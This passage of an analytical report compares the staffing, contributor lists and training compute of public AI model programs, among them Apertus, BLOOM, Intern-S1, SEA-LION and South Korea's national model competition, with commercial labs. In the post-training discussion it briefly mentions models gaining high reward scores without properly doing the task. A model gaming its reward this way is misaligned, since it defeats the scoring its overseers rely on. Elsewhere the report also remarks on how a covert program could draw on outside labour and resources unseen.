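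One part of the mission, the Genesis Open Models Initiative, is closer to AuroraGPT. The department announced it on August 7, 2026, according to Sina's *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026). Companies, national laboratories and universities are to develop a series of models for science together, and anyone will be able to download the parameters. It is unclear how many people will work on the models. If the initiative mixes company employees with laboratory scientists on loan, its staff will be even harder to count than AuroraGPT's.

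Borrowing on this scale has also caused friction. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, has disputed reports that the office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A laboratory can lend a few dozen scientists without attracting much attention, but a program that draws on many laboratories at once is more likely to leave other researchers short of money or colleagues, and they may complain in public.

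## Universities and supercomputing centers together: European public models

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built Switzerland's Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the computer they used. They released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The Swiss team named everyone it counted as a contributor and sorted them by role, whereas Argonne has published little more than the names of its working groups' leaders. Apertus therefore gives a much clearer view of how a public program divides its work.

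### The 102 names

Hernández-Cano and colleagues list 17 people in the core team, 70 contributors, 12 advisors and three leads, or 102 in all. They come from ten institutions, including a law firm, but the whole core team belongs to ETH Zurich, EPFL or both. An appendix sorts the same people by type of work:

| Type of work | Names |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12 |
| Pretraining data | 25 |
| Post-training | 35 |
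| Evaluation | 19 |
| Infrastructure | 16 |
| Advice | 12 |
| Leadership | 3 |

The rows add up to 122 because 17 people appear in more than one. The other 85 appear in only one, which suggests that most contributors had a fairly narrow task. Pretraining and infrastructure, the two areas closest to the training run, have 28 names between them.

Fifteen of the 102 people work for CSCS. All 15 are listed under infrastructure and two are also advisors, but none is in the core team. The core team count of 17 therefore excludes everyone at the center that kept the machine running, although the training run depended on them.

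The report on the first version of Apertus gives no job titles, so it can't be used to count the students, but the core team included at least one. The report on the next version, *Apertus 1.5* by Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), cites master's theses by two members of its own core team, Yixuan Xu and Raphael Kreft. Xu was also in the core team for the first version, and Xu's thesis, dated August 2025, supplied the settings for a training method that stops the model from memorizing text word for word. The total number of students is probably much higher, since doctoral students do much of the research at most universities.

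The report's acknowledgments list another 37 people by name, and including them would raise the count from 102 to 139. The acknowledgments also include several whole groups, such as the management teams of the three institutions and the research team at Hugging Face.

The report does not list working hours either. If the core team worked full time and the other 85 people spent between a tenth and a half of their time on the project, it would have had roughly 25 to 60 full-time equivalents. Those shares are guesses, and some of the core team may have had other research to do.

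### The computation

By the usual formula, the larger model took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The team's figure is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7 percent higher, because it also counts smaller operations that the formula ignores. By either figure, Apertus-70B took more than one and a half times as much computing as Falcon-180B. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text took about another 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

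The training ran on Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. The team started training the larger model on 2,048 chips and, after 4.4 trillion tokens, doubled the number to 4,096, or 38 percent of the machine. The run used about 6 million chip-hours, not counting failures, downtime and some early slow periods. This works out to about 290 trillion operations per second per chip, or 30 percent of the nominal peak, at the low end of what large runs usually achieve.

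The run lasted several months. The team estimates it could repeat the training in about 90 days on 4,096 chips now that the setup works. It had planned to use 9 trillion tokens, but its schedule for the learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) let it continue to 15 trillion without starting again.

This was a large run for a public institution, but it was well short of the frontier. Imanol Schlag, one of the three leads, says Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models, according to CSCS (2026). An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best US models when it came out, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

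### What went wrong on Alps, and who fixed it

Most of the team's difficulties came from the computer and its software rather than the model itself. The larger run produced an invalid error value only once, probably because of a hardware fault, and the team resumed training from a saved copy.

At first the training speed varied widely, partly because the shared disks could not keep up with the many small reads that training requires. The engineers moved the data to flash storage. Another cause was a feature of Nvidia's driver that moved blocks of memory between the two halves of the GH200, an ordinary processor and an AI chip. A bug in this feature flooded some processor cores with interruptions, which slowed any training process on those cores, so the engineers switched the feature off.

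The GH200's shared memory caused a second problem. Linux was not designed for such a machine, and its background processes sometimes took memory intended for the training software. The engineers confined those processes and added a test that keeps a node out of a job unless at least 90 percent of its AI chips' memory is free. They also had to patch a Linux kernel fault that crashed whole nodes, and match the versions of two network libraries that did not work well together.

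Hernández-Cano and colleagues credit CSCS engineers with tuning the hardware and software, working closely with the researchers. Industry partners helped with the driver and Linux faults. Xu and colleagues report that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which makes the network, corrected a communication protocol during the same period. The reports don't link most fixes to individuals, so readers can't tell how many of the 15 named CSCS staff were essential, or how many people at HPE and Nvidia took part.

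Automation reduced the need for people to watch the run. At full scale, hardware failed every few hours, so the software saved the model's state every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. Each job also queued its successor and saved its work before its time ran out, and spare nodes were available to replace broken ones. This took engineering work in advance, but it probably meant fewer people on call at night.

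The researchers tried a less precise number format on the smaller model, which made training 26 percent faster. After about 300 billion tokens the error rose sharply, and they had to undo the change. They also suspect that they set the larger model's learning rate too low, but the schedule left no time to test other values at full scale.

### What changed with Apertus 1.5

The three institutions released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026, with the same three leads. The new version can understand images and audio, handles texts four times as long and has an optional reasoning mode. The team did not train it from scratch. It continued from the parameters of the first version, with about 2 trillion more tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model and 4 trillion for the smaller one. That took

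6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion + 6 × 8 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about a seventh of what the two original models had needed. The list of names nevertheless grew by more than a quarter.

| | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 17 | 23 |
| Contributors | 70 | 94 |
| Advisors | 12 | 11 |
| Leads | 3 | 3 |
| All names | 102 | 131 |
| CSCS staff among them | 15 | 16 |
| Names under pretraining | 12 | 7 |
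| Names under post-training | 35 | 50 |
| Pretraining FLOP, both sizes | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

Post-training accounts for much of the growth. The new version was trained on problems whose answers software can check, and the team had to create those problems first. Six groups of four to six people each handled one kind, such as code, logic puzzles or tool use. Most of these people appear nowhere else in the appendix, which would fit short student projects, though the report doesn't describe them that way. Another 14 people worked on images and audio, and ten studied the model's inner workings.

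The meaning of "core team" also seems to have widened. The team's 23 members now include Sean Carroll, whom the appendix lists only under management, and Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead. Comparing 17 with 23 therefore overstates the growth in the number of people whose main job was to build the model.

The two lists share only 44 people. Of the 17 original core members, six are still in the core team, two are now ordinary contributors and nine no longer appear. Together, the lists name 189 different people over about a year.

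Turnover was far lower at the computing center. Thirteen of the 15 CSCS staff on the first list are also on the second, compared with 31 of the other 87 people. The center presumably has more permanent posts, whereas students graduate and research contracts end. This continuity helped when communication between the chips slowed down again during the new runs. The engineers found the causes faster because they had seen similar faults before.

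Spreading the work over so many people and institutions led to some avoidable mistakes. The team had to discard its first attempt at training the smaller model, partly because a large share of the English, mathematics and code data was missing. The files were in different people's personal directories, nobody had made a full inventory, and the launch program found only some of them. Later, the supercomputer's automatic cleanup deleted parts of the prepared data, and the team had to regenerate them.

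Many image datasets contain only links, so the team had to download pictures from a huge number of sites, a few of which were on security blacklists. The downloads set off alarms at CSCS, and repeated attempts then led internet providers to block an address that other scientists on Alps also used. The team stopped collecting images until it had built a better filter with the center's network and security staff.

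Xu and colleagues also report that the recorded pretraining runs used about 2 million of the 9 million chip-hours allocated to the project for its whole duration. The rest had to cover post-training, evaluation, trial runs and failed attempts, and the team may not have used all of it.

The team had to share Alps with other researchers. For about two weeks another project needed the whole machine, and the team could train Apertus only at night and on weekends. The team then stopped training the larger model before using all its image and audio data, because it moved the chips to the next Apertus model. Version 2.0 is due in 2027. Lavrovsky told Ibrahim that the project's share of public computing is debated, so using this much of a shared machine has caused some friction in Switzerland too.

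### BLOOM: a thousand participants, a small training crew

BLOOM was an earlier and much larger collaboration. BigScience, a group of volunteers that Hugging Face brought together, trained the model in 2022 on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that the French state pays for. The model had 176 billion parameters and learned from about 366 billion tokens:

6 × 176 billion × 366 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training BLOOM took about a sixteenth of the computing used for Apertus-70B, even though BLOOM has two and a half times as many parameters. When BLOOM was trained, developers generally used far less text to train large models than they do now.

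More than 1,000 people took part in BigScience, and the paper on the model has about 390 authors (listed in Hernández-Cano et al.). Dozens of people worked on the model's software and data for a year, and a smaller team prepared and ran the training. Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training, and they had help from volunteers, the French computing center and engineers at Nvidia and Microsoft.

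Apertus used 16 times as much compute as BLOOM but had about a tenth as many named contributors as BLOOM had participants. The size of an open collaboration evidently depends much more on how it recruits and credits people than on the size of the training run.

Few people had experience with large training runs, and some of BLOOM's contributors later worked on models in other countries. BLOOM's author list includes Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow, two of the three people who later ran Falcon's pretraining in Abu Dhabi, and María Grandury, who contributed to the first Apertus. A government looking for experienced staff in 2023 could have started with this list.

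### Projects that publish a budget

Some other European programs are easier to describe by budget than by team size. OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, brings together 20 universities, companies and computing centers and had a budget of €37.4 million at its launch. The Dutch government put €13.5 million into GPT-NL, a national model that the research organization TNO is developing with the country's forensic institute and SURF, the computing cooperative of its universities. Neither total specifies the share spent on salaries, so they can't be converted into full-time equivalents. Salaries also vary widely among OpenEuroLLM's partners, and a doctoral student in one country can cost a fraction of what a senior engineer costs in another.

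EuroLLM, a separate project by universities and companies, is more useful for comparing author counts. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens, using roughly 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and its technical report lists fewer than 20 authors. The project was much smaller than Apertus, but like Apertus it covers many languages and relied on a public supercomputer, so an academic consortium's report does not have to list a hundred authors.

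### Why academic lists are long

Researchers need publications to advance their careers, and a university loses almost nothing by listing many authors. The first Apertus report refers to 20 related papers, and many of the people who wrote them are among the 102. Matteo Pagliardini, for example, is listed under pretraining and was first author on the paper that introduced the model's optimizer. Another team could use the optimizer from the paper without hiring him. Similarly, the Apertus team could have trained Apertus 1.5 without the ten people who studied its inner workings, though some of their findings helped.

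Supporting many languages adds many more people to a team. The first Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, and its post-training covered 149. Some of this work needed local specialists. All six people who prepared Swiss German audio for the new version work at FHNW, a university of applied sciences. Speakers of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, helped with translation. A government that wanted a model for code or weapons research could skip nearly all of this language work.

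The team also took legal compliance more seriously than most developers do. The first version's advisors include two lawyers from the firm Vischer. The team removed the pages of websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from older collections, which cut the main English dataset from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text. The Apertus 1.5 report lists nine people under data and compliance but doesn't separate the two jobs, so it is unclear how many of them a less careful program could do without.

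### Work that the lists leave out

The lists of 102 and 131 names leave out other work. The appendix has no category for CSCS's network and security teams, who were needed for the image download filter, or for the staff who look after the center's power supply and lake-water cooling. HPE and Nvidia built the machine and helped repair it, but none of their employees are listed.

The team also saved much labor by building on other people's work. It adapted its training software from Nvidia's and its tokenizer from that of the French company Mistral, and took most of its multilingual text from a dataset that Hugging Face developed with some of the Swiss researchers. Four Hugging Face developers appear in the acknowledgments, but the rest of this labor is not included in the headcount. A program could use most of these resources without telling their makers, so using them reduces both the number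 of people it has to employ and the number who need to know about it.

People outside the Apertus team did much of the testing and almost all of the work of bringing the model to users. A month before the technical launch of Apertus 1.5, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organizations tested it. One company, OnPrem.ai, found that a faulty setting let the larger model output made-up results for tools it had called. For the first version, a separate organization ran the international chat service. With help from Amazon and public computing centers in Australia and Singapore, it arranged 115,000 chip-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries for September 2025 alone, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). Most of these people were involved only because Apertus was meant for the public, so a program serving only a few government users would need far fewer of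 them.

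## State laboratories and subsidized companies in Asia

The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is one of China's "New R&D Institutes", according to *Profile Shanghai AI Lab driving both AI safety and development* by MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, previously worked at IBM and the online retailer JD.com. The largest model in the laboratory's *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) had 20 billion parameters. Its newer Intern-S1 family, built for scientific work, goes up to a trillion.

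### Two lists of 177 names

The technical reports on the family's two largest models, *Intern-S1* (2025) and *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), each list 177 names. Xiangyu Zhao appears twice on the first list, either by mistake or because two people share the name. The lists share 94 names, so together they credit about 260 people over roughly seven months.

Both lists are alphabetical and give no roles, so readers can't tell the core team from people who helped briefly. They don't give employers either, and some of the 177 may be students or staff of partner institutions. Zhou is on both lists but, as a director, probably spends little time training models.

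| | Intern-S1 | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Date of report | August 2025 | March 2026 |
| Names listed | 177 | 177 |
| Total parameters | 241 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active per token | 28 billion | 22 billion |
| Starting point | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | Intern-S1 |
| Additional training tokens | 5 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Estimated FLOP for this stage | 6.6–8.4 × 10²³ | 7.9 × 10²³ |

The laboratory built Intern-S1 by further training a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already published. The team wanted to save computing power and concentrate on science. The further training was mostly on text, and more than half of the tokens came from scientific material. The lower FLOP estimate in the table counts only the language model's 22 billion active parameters. The higher one also counts the part that processes images, which most of the training did not use.

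The team built Intern-S1-Pro by copying experts from Intern-S1 until the model had four times as many, then continuing training. The copies start out alike and specialize as they train. The model has 512 experts and uses eight of them for each token, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). Argonne's planned trillion-parameter model, which would have used all its parameters for every token, would have needed about 50 times as much computing as Intern-S1-Pro's continued training.

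Each of the two stages used about a ninth as much computing as Apertus-70B, yet both lists of names are longer than either Swiss list. Part of the reason may be the range of subjects, since Intern-S1-Pro covers more than 100 specialized tasks in chemistry, materials, biology and earth science. The laboratory also maintains its own training software. But the number of names did not grow when the model quadrupled in size.

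AI models did much of the data preparation. For Intern-S1, a language model examined a few hundred sample pages from each website and helped decide whether to keep, rewrite or discard everything from that site. For Intern-S1-Pro, other models captioned figures from scientific papers, which produced about 270 billion tokens of training data, more than people could have written by hand.

Shanghai AI Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室) does not seem to publish an official figure for its total staff. In August 2025 it advertised more than 100 positions for new graduates, across six types of job that included research, engineering, operations and support. An institute that recruits this many graduates in one year probably has at least several hundred employees, but many of them may never work on an Intern model.

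### Pretraining by companies

The laboratory has continued to build on models from companies. 赵 (2026) reported in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* that in September 2026 the laboratory had two new models, Intern-S2 and Atria Dawn Preview, on China's national supercomputing platform. Atria Dawn Preview is based on GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from Z.ai. Another Shanghai institute started a project whose largest model is based on one from DeepSeek.

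For several of these models, a private company did the original pretraining, and its employees are not on the state laboratory's list of names. The count of 177 people for Intern-S1 is therefore poor evidence of how many people a state would need to train such a model from scratch, though it is better evidence of how many it might credit for adapting one. The private companies' role also casts doubt on MERICS's description of state-backed laboratories as frontrunners in China's development of advanced AI, although that description may still hold for scientific uses.

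### LLM-jp's 1,500 participants

Japan's LLM-jp is an open research group run from the National Institute of Informatics. It began in May 2023 and had more than 1,500 participants from universities and companies about a year later, according to *LLM-jp* (2024). The group holds monthly study meetings, in person and online, so some participants may only listen to talks.

LLM-jp's training team must be much smaller than its membership, as was the case for BLOOM, but the team's exact size is unclear. The membership is a better measure of how many people in Japan are interested in building language models and how many the institute could ask for help.

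### SEA-LION's adapted models

*SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 authors from AI Singapore, a national program based at the National University of Singapore, and from Nanyang Technological University. That is slightly more than the 27 listed for Falcon-H1, although the Falcon team trained its models from scratch.

The SEA-LION team's recent models all adapt ones that companies have published:

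- Version 3.5 builds on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a competing model.
- Version 4 builds on Gemma, with about 500 billion more tokens in 11 languages, and on Alibaba's Qwen, with about 100 billion in seven.
- Version 4.8, from September 2026, builds on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

For the team's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the usual formula gives

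6 × 70 billion × 200 billion ≈ 8.4 × 10²² FLOP,

which is about a seventy-fifth of what Meta had used for the original. Much of the staff's work was probably on data and tests for languages that the original developers had neglected, and that work doesn't shrink with the training run.

Further training can still improve a model substantially. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that it raised the larger Nemotron model's score on a set of Southeast Asian language tests from 49.3 to 63.4. The team has now used models from four companies, so it doesn't depend on any single supplier, but it needs at least one of them to keep publishing good models.

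The title page of the newest report credits AI Singapore's "AI Products Pillar" instead of individual authors, so comparing the two title pages doesn't show whether the team has grown since 2025.

### South Korea's competition

South Korea's government subsidizes companies to compete against one another. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched its national model project in June 2025 and initially chose five teams (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The goal was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The state provides computing, the companies provide the staff, and the ministry eliminates teams in rounds.

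Four teams took part in the second evaluation. On August 18, 2026, the ministry announced that the consortia led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage would continue and that Motif Technologies, another startup, had been eliminated (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores. Its model had scored 47 on an independent index of AI performance, compared with 37 for Upstage's, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The objection evidently failed, since only three teams were left in October.

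The ministry assigned 40 of the 100 points to standard tests, 35 to expert judgments and 25 to users' judgments. The totals were close, and the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that Motif had fallen behind on its model's usability and usefulness. Ryu also said that Motif had a small research staff, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

That remark is one of the few public clues to the size of any team in the competition. Though vague, it suggests that a small group can do better on technical tests than teams led by two of the country's largest business groups. Making a model pleasant and practical to use may take more people, or at least different people.

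### How much computing the state lends

In the third round, the government will provide about 1,000 chips for six months. Officials put the cost at around 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) per team, or 120 billion won in total, based on chip rental prices.

If each team gets 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which have a nominal peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses 30 percent of that, it could perform

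1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 15.7 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is over 1.5 times what training Apertus-70B took. A team would also have to fit its trial runs and failed attempts into that amount, unless it used its own chips. If the 1,000 chips are a total for all three teams, each could do only a third as much.

### Who is on the government's payroll

The people who train these models work for the companies and their partners. The government staff on the project seem to be mainly officials who write rules, arrange the supply of chips and organize evaluations. A count of government employees would therefore include almost nobody who can train a model, even though the state pays for much of the computing.

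Because the competition is public and has to look fair, its evaluation involved many people who had no part in training. About 1,400 members of the public applied to judge the models. The ministry drew 200 of them at random, and 185 completed the task. Their votes did not affect which team was eliminated. Experts also judged the models, and the firm that runs the performance index checked whether anyone had trained a model to do well on its tests.

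Even the companies might find it hard to say exactly how many people work on a state-supported model. An engineer at SK Telecom could work on the national model and a commercial product based on it on the same day. The companies' technical reports may list contributors, but those lists won't separate state-supported work from the rest. Company staff would barely appear on the state's own payroll, whether the state used them openly or in secret.

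Eliminating teams also spreads experience, because each eliminated team has people who have trained a large model and can use what they learned at their employer or elsewhere.

### A larger program from 2027

The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. A separate program for models closer to the frontier is due to start a month later, and it is unclear how the two programs will divide the work, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

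The new program's budget shows the same division between public equipment and private labor. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, in return for shares. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data, which leaves no public money for salaries. The companies have to match the investment with private funds, and presumably they will pay the staff.

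That could change if the government set up a special company to run the program. At the end of September 2026 the ministry said it had not decided whether to do so. Such a company could hire its own team, as the Technology Innovation Institute did for Falcon. It could also borrow engineers from its private shareholders, and those engineers might stay on the shareholders' payrolls.

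## Staffing compared with commercial labs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) took both numbers from the registration documents for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic filed the amended version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on November 2. Companies answer to regulators for the contents of these documents, so the 5,300 figure is probably the most reliable staff total for any leading AI lab.

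The only staffing figures for OpenAI come from the press. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000, mostly in product development, engineering, research and sales. Palazzolo's organization chart *OpenAI* still listed roughly 4,500 in July, so at least one of these round numbers may have been out of date. Google does not seem to publish a staff total for Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

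These figures all count employees, so comparing them with a list of contributors, such as Falcon-H1's 27 names, would be misleading. Anthropic's total for the end of 2024 is more informative. The company was already selling one of the strongest models of the time with fewer than a thousand employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the team that trained the model must have been considerably smaller.

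### Nine models side by side

Lists of named contributors allow a fairer comparison, but few companies still publish useful ones. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 people but does not disclose how much compute was used to train the model. Two older commercial models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, have both a contributor list and enough published detail to estimate their training compute.

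Meta's report on Llama 3 names more than 500 people. It lists about 200 as core contributors, defined as people who worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its duration. The others worked on it for at least a fifth. DeepSeek credits about 200 people, of whom about 150 work in research and engineering. The rest are data annotators or business and compliance staff.

The table also includes Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, the US nonprofit whose dataset Intel's Mula group used. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its author list, as cited in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), has 67 names. The first 30, probably the core team, are in alphabetical order, followed by another 31 in alphabetical order and then six senior researchers.

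| Model | Developer | Report or release | Estimated FLOP | Core team | Named contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | public collaboration | 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | unclear | about 390 |
| Falcon-180B | state institute | November 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | probably under 14 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | company | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about 200 | over 500 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | company | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | not stated | about 200 |
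| Falcon-H1 34B | state institute | July 2025 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 27 |
| Apertus-70B | universities and state computing center | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 17 | 102 |
| AuroraGPT-7B | national laboratory | 2025 | 8.4 × 10²² | unclear | at least 27 |
| Olmo 3 32B | nonprofit | December 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | probably 30 | 67 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | state laboratory | March 2026 | 7.9 × 10²³ (further training) | not stated | 177 |

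The FLOP column covers only the model in each row, but many of the contributor lists also include people who worked on smaller models in the same family. AuroraGPT has no published contributor list, so its figure is only a minimum.

### Whether staff grows with computation

Falcon-180B took ten times as much computing as BLOOM, but its paper lists only 14 authors, compared with about 390 for BLOOM's. BLOOM welcomed volunteers, while TII paid a small group with experience of large training runs, and this difference explains the author counts far better than the amount of computing does.

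Llama 3.1 405B and Apertus-70B had staffing more in proportion to their computing. Meta's model took six times as much computing, and its report lists about five times as many names. The gap between the core teams is larger, at roughly 200 people to 17, partly because Meta's list also covers two smaller models and experiments with images, video and speech, which the first Apertus did not have.

Meta's definitions make a rough estimate of full-time equivalents possible. Suppose that everyone worked full time while on the project. The 200 core contributors were there for between two-thirds and all of it, and the other 300 or so for between a fifth and two-thirds. The work then comes to

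200 × 2/3 + 300 × 1/5 ≈ 190

full-time equivalents at the low end and

200 × 1 + 300 × 2/3 = 400

at the high end. The equivalent guess for Apertus was 25 to 60. Meta therefore used somewhere between 3 and 16 times as much labor for 6 times as much computing, a range too wide to settle whether the two rise together.

Falcon-180B had 14 named contributors and DeepSeek-V3 had about 200. Training the two models took almost the same amount of computation, but DeepSeek-V3 is far more capable. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Falcon-180B answers about 70 percent of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3's base model about 87 percent. The larger team is not necessarily the reason, because DeepSeek published its model more than a year after TII did and used a more efficient design. DeepSeek-V3 used about a fifth as many parameters for each token, so it could be trained on more than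 four times as many tokens with slightly less computation.

TII's later work allows a comparison within the same institute. Falcon-H1 34B took about as much computing to train as Falcon-180B and lists 27 names, up from 14. Its developers report that it matches or beats Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, both far stronger than Falcon-180B. A state institute therefore closed much of the gap with commercial labs within two years, with far fewer than 200 people. Better methods and more training text probably account for most of the gain.

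Across all nine models, there is hardly any relationship between computation and the number of names credited. The rank correlation is about 0.1, and it becomes slightly negative without Llama 3.1 405B. The sample is small and each model credits people differently, so these figures can't establish a general rule, and a careful count of full-time equivalents might show a clearer pattern. Still, they don't support estimating a program's staff from the size of its training run.

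Adding chips to a training run takes relatively few additional people once a team has software that can use the extra chips and recover when they fail. Most of the work at a larger scale goes into that software. The cases in which one group trained at two scales are consistent with this. The first Falcon team went from its 40-billion-parameter model to one that took more than 15 times as much computing, and the Swiss engineers doubled the number of chips partway through a run.

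The owner of a larger training run does have a reason to hire more people, because a failed run could waste more money. Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours, which would cost $60 million to $90 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. Hiring a few dozen more engineers to reduce the risk of failure costs little by comparison. Rich companies would therefore tend to put more staff on larger runs, even if those runs could have gone ahead without the extra people.

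### Where the companies' extra people work

Experiments account for part of the staffing gap. Final training runs use only part of a company's research computing, and DeepSeek says its $5.6 million training cost for V3 leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Researchers need chips to test new designs, data mixtures and training methods, so a lab with more chips can keep more researchers busy.

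Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The Apertus project's entire allocation was 9 million chip-hours, worth perhaps $18 million to $27 million at the same rental prices. Anthropic's six-month spending was about 330 to 500 times that amount. Much of it presumably went to serving customers, but even if only a tenth was for research, Anthropic had at least 30 times as much to spend on experiments. Hiring more researchers would not have let the Swiss team test another learning rate at full scale.

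Post-training needs a different kind of labor. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is scored, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. People have to invent the tasks, write the scoring software and notice when the model gets a good score without doing the task properly. Six small groups did this for Apertus 1.5. A company that wants its model to handle hundreds of kinds of office work, programming and science needs many more such groups or must buy the tasks from suppliers.

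Post-training once took very little computing. It used about 5,000 of the 2.79 million chip-hours in DeepSeek-V3's official training, or 0.2 percent. In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI said it had used about as much computing on reinforcement learning, a post-training method, as on pretraining for its Grok 4 model. As post-training has grown, a small team that can run pretraining well has a smaller share of the skills needed to train a model.

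The companies' lists also omit much of the post-training labor. For InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI hired about 40 contract workers to write and rank answers. Companies have hired far more contract workers for later models, often through other firms, so the gap between commercial and state staffing is probably wider than the contributor lists show.

Products and customer service add thousands more people to commercial labs' payrolls. A company with paying users needs engineers to keep the service running at all hours, and staff for billing, support and contracts. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, 14 times as high as a year earlier, and its headcount grew quickly over the same period. OpenAI reportedly planned to hire in sales and product development, among other areas. Falcon and Apertus users can download and run the models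 themselves, which spares the developers most of that work.

Safety testing also takes more people, especially at companies that serve the public. Meta had 62 employees attempt hacking exercises to see whether Llama 3 made attackers more effective, and OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe GPT-4 before its release. The Apertus team did its own tests and defined nine classes of harm, ranging from discrimination to the undermining of humanitarian work. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that the models can still produce toxic output and that nobody should use them in the real world without extensive further adaptation and testing. This leaves part of the work to whoever deploys the model, an option that a company running its own chatbot doesn't have.

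Pay affects who works at a lab more than it affects the size of its staff. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic's average cost per employee was $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, which is nearly $1.3 million a year. At this rate, the whole launch budget of OpenEuroLLM, a project of 20 institutions, would pay for about 30 Anthropic employees for one year.

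*Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that stock made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion in staff costs. The rest comes to roughly $450,000 per person a year in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. A well-funded state institute could match the cash for a few people it badly needed, but it has no shares to offer that might multiply in value. It would have to attract them with other things, such as interesting work, a powerful computer or a sense of duty.

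Very high pay should, if anything, lead a company to hire fewer people. According to 杨, Anthropic writes in its filing that the density of talent matters more than the amount. But its computing bill in the first half of 2026 was 2.8 times its personnel bill, so another expert who can make better use of the chips may be worth the expense. At a university, by contrast, doctoral students cost relatively little and computing time is scarce, which helps explain why Apertus lists so many names for its size. High pay also doesn't guarantee that people stay. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after one year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

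Product and customer service staff probably account for most of the difference between a company with thousands of employees and a state team with dozens. They account for much less of the difference in contributor lists, because the 500 people Meta lists and the 200 DeepSeek lists are largely technical staff. Experiments and post-training are more likely explanations for that difference, but neither company reports enough about working hours to show how much each contributes.

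### What small teams take from others

Small teams can train large models partly because thousands of other people have already done much of the work. Dozens of people prepared the software and data for BLOOM, while Hugging Face estimates that pretraining takes two or three people. Most of that difference comes from software and data that a new team can now download instead of preparing itself.

The Swiss team that built Apertus started from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's free framework for training across many chips. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, the team added its own data format, more detailed logging, and support for its new activation function, loss function and optimizer. These additions took skilled work, but the team did not have to work out how to divide a 70-billion-parameter model among thousands of chips.

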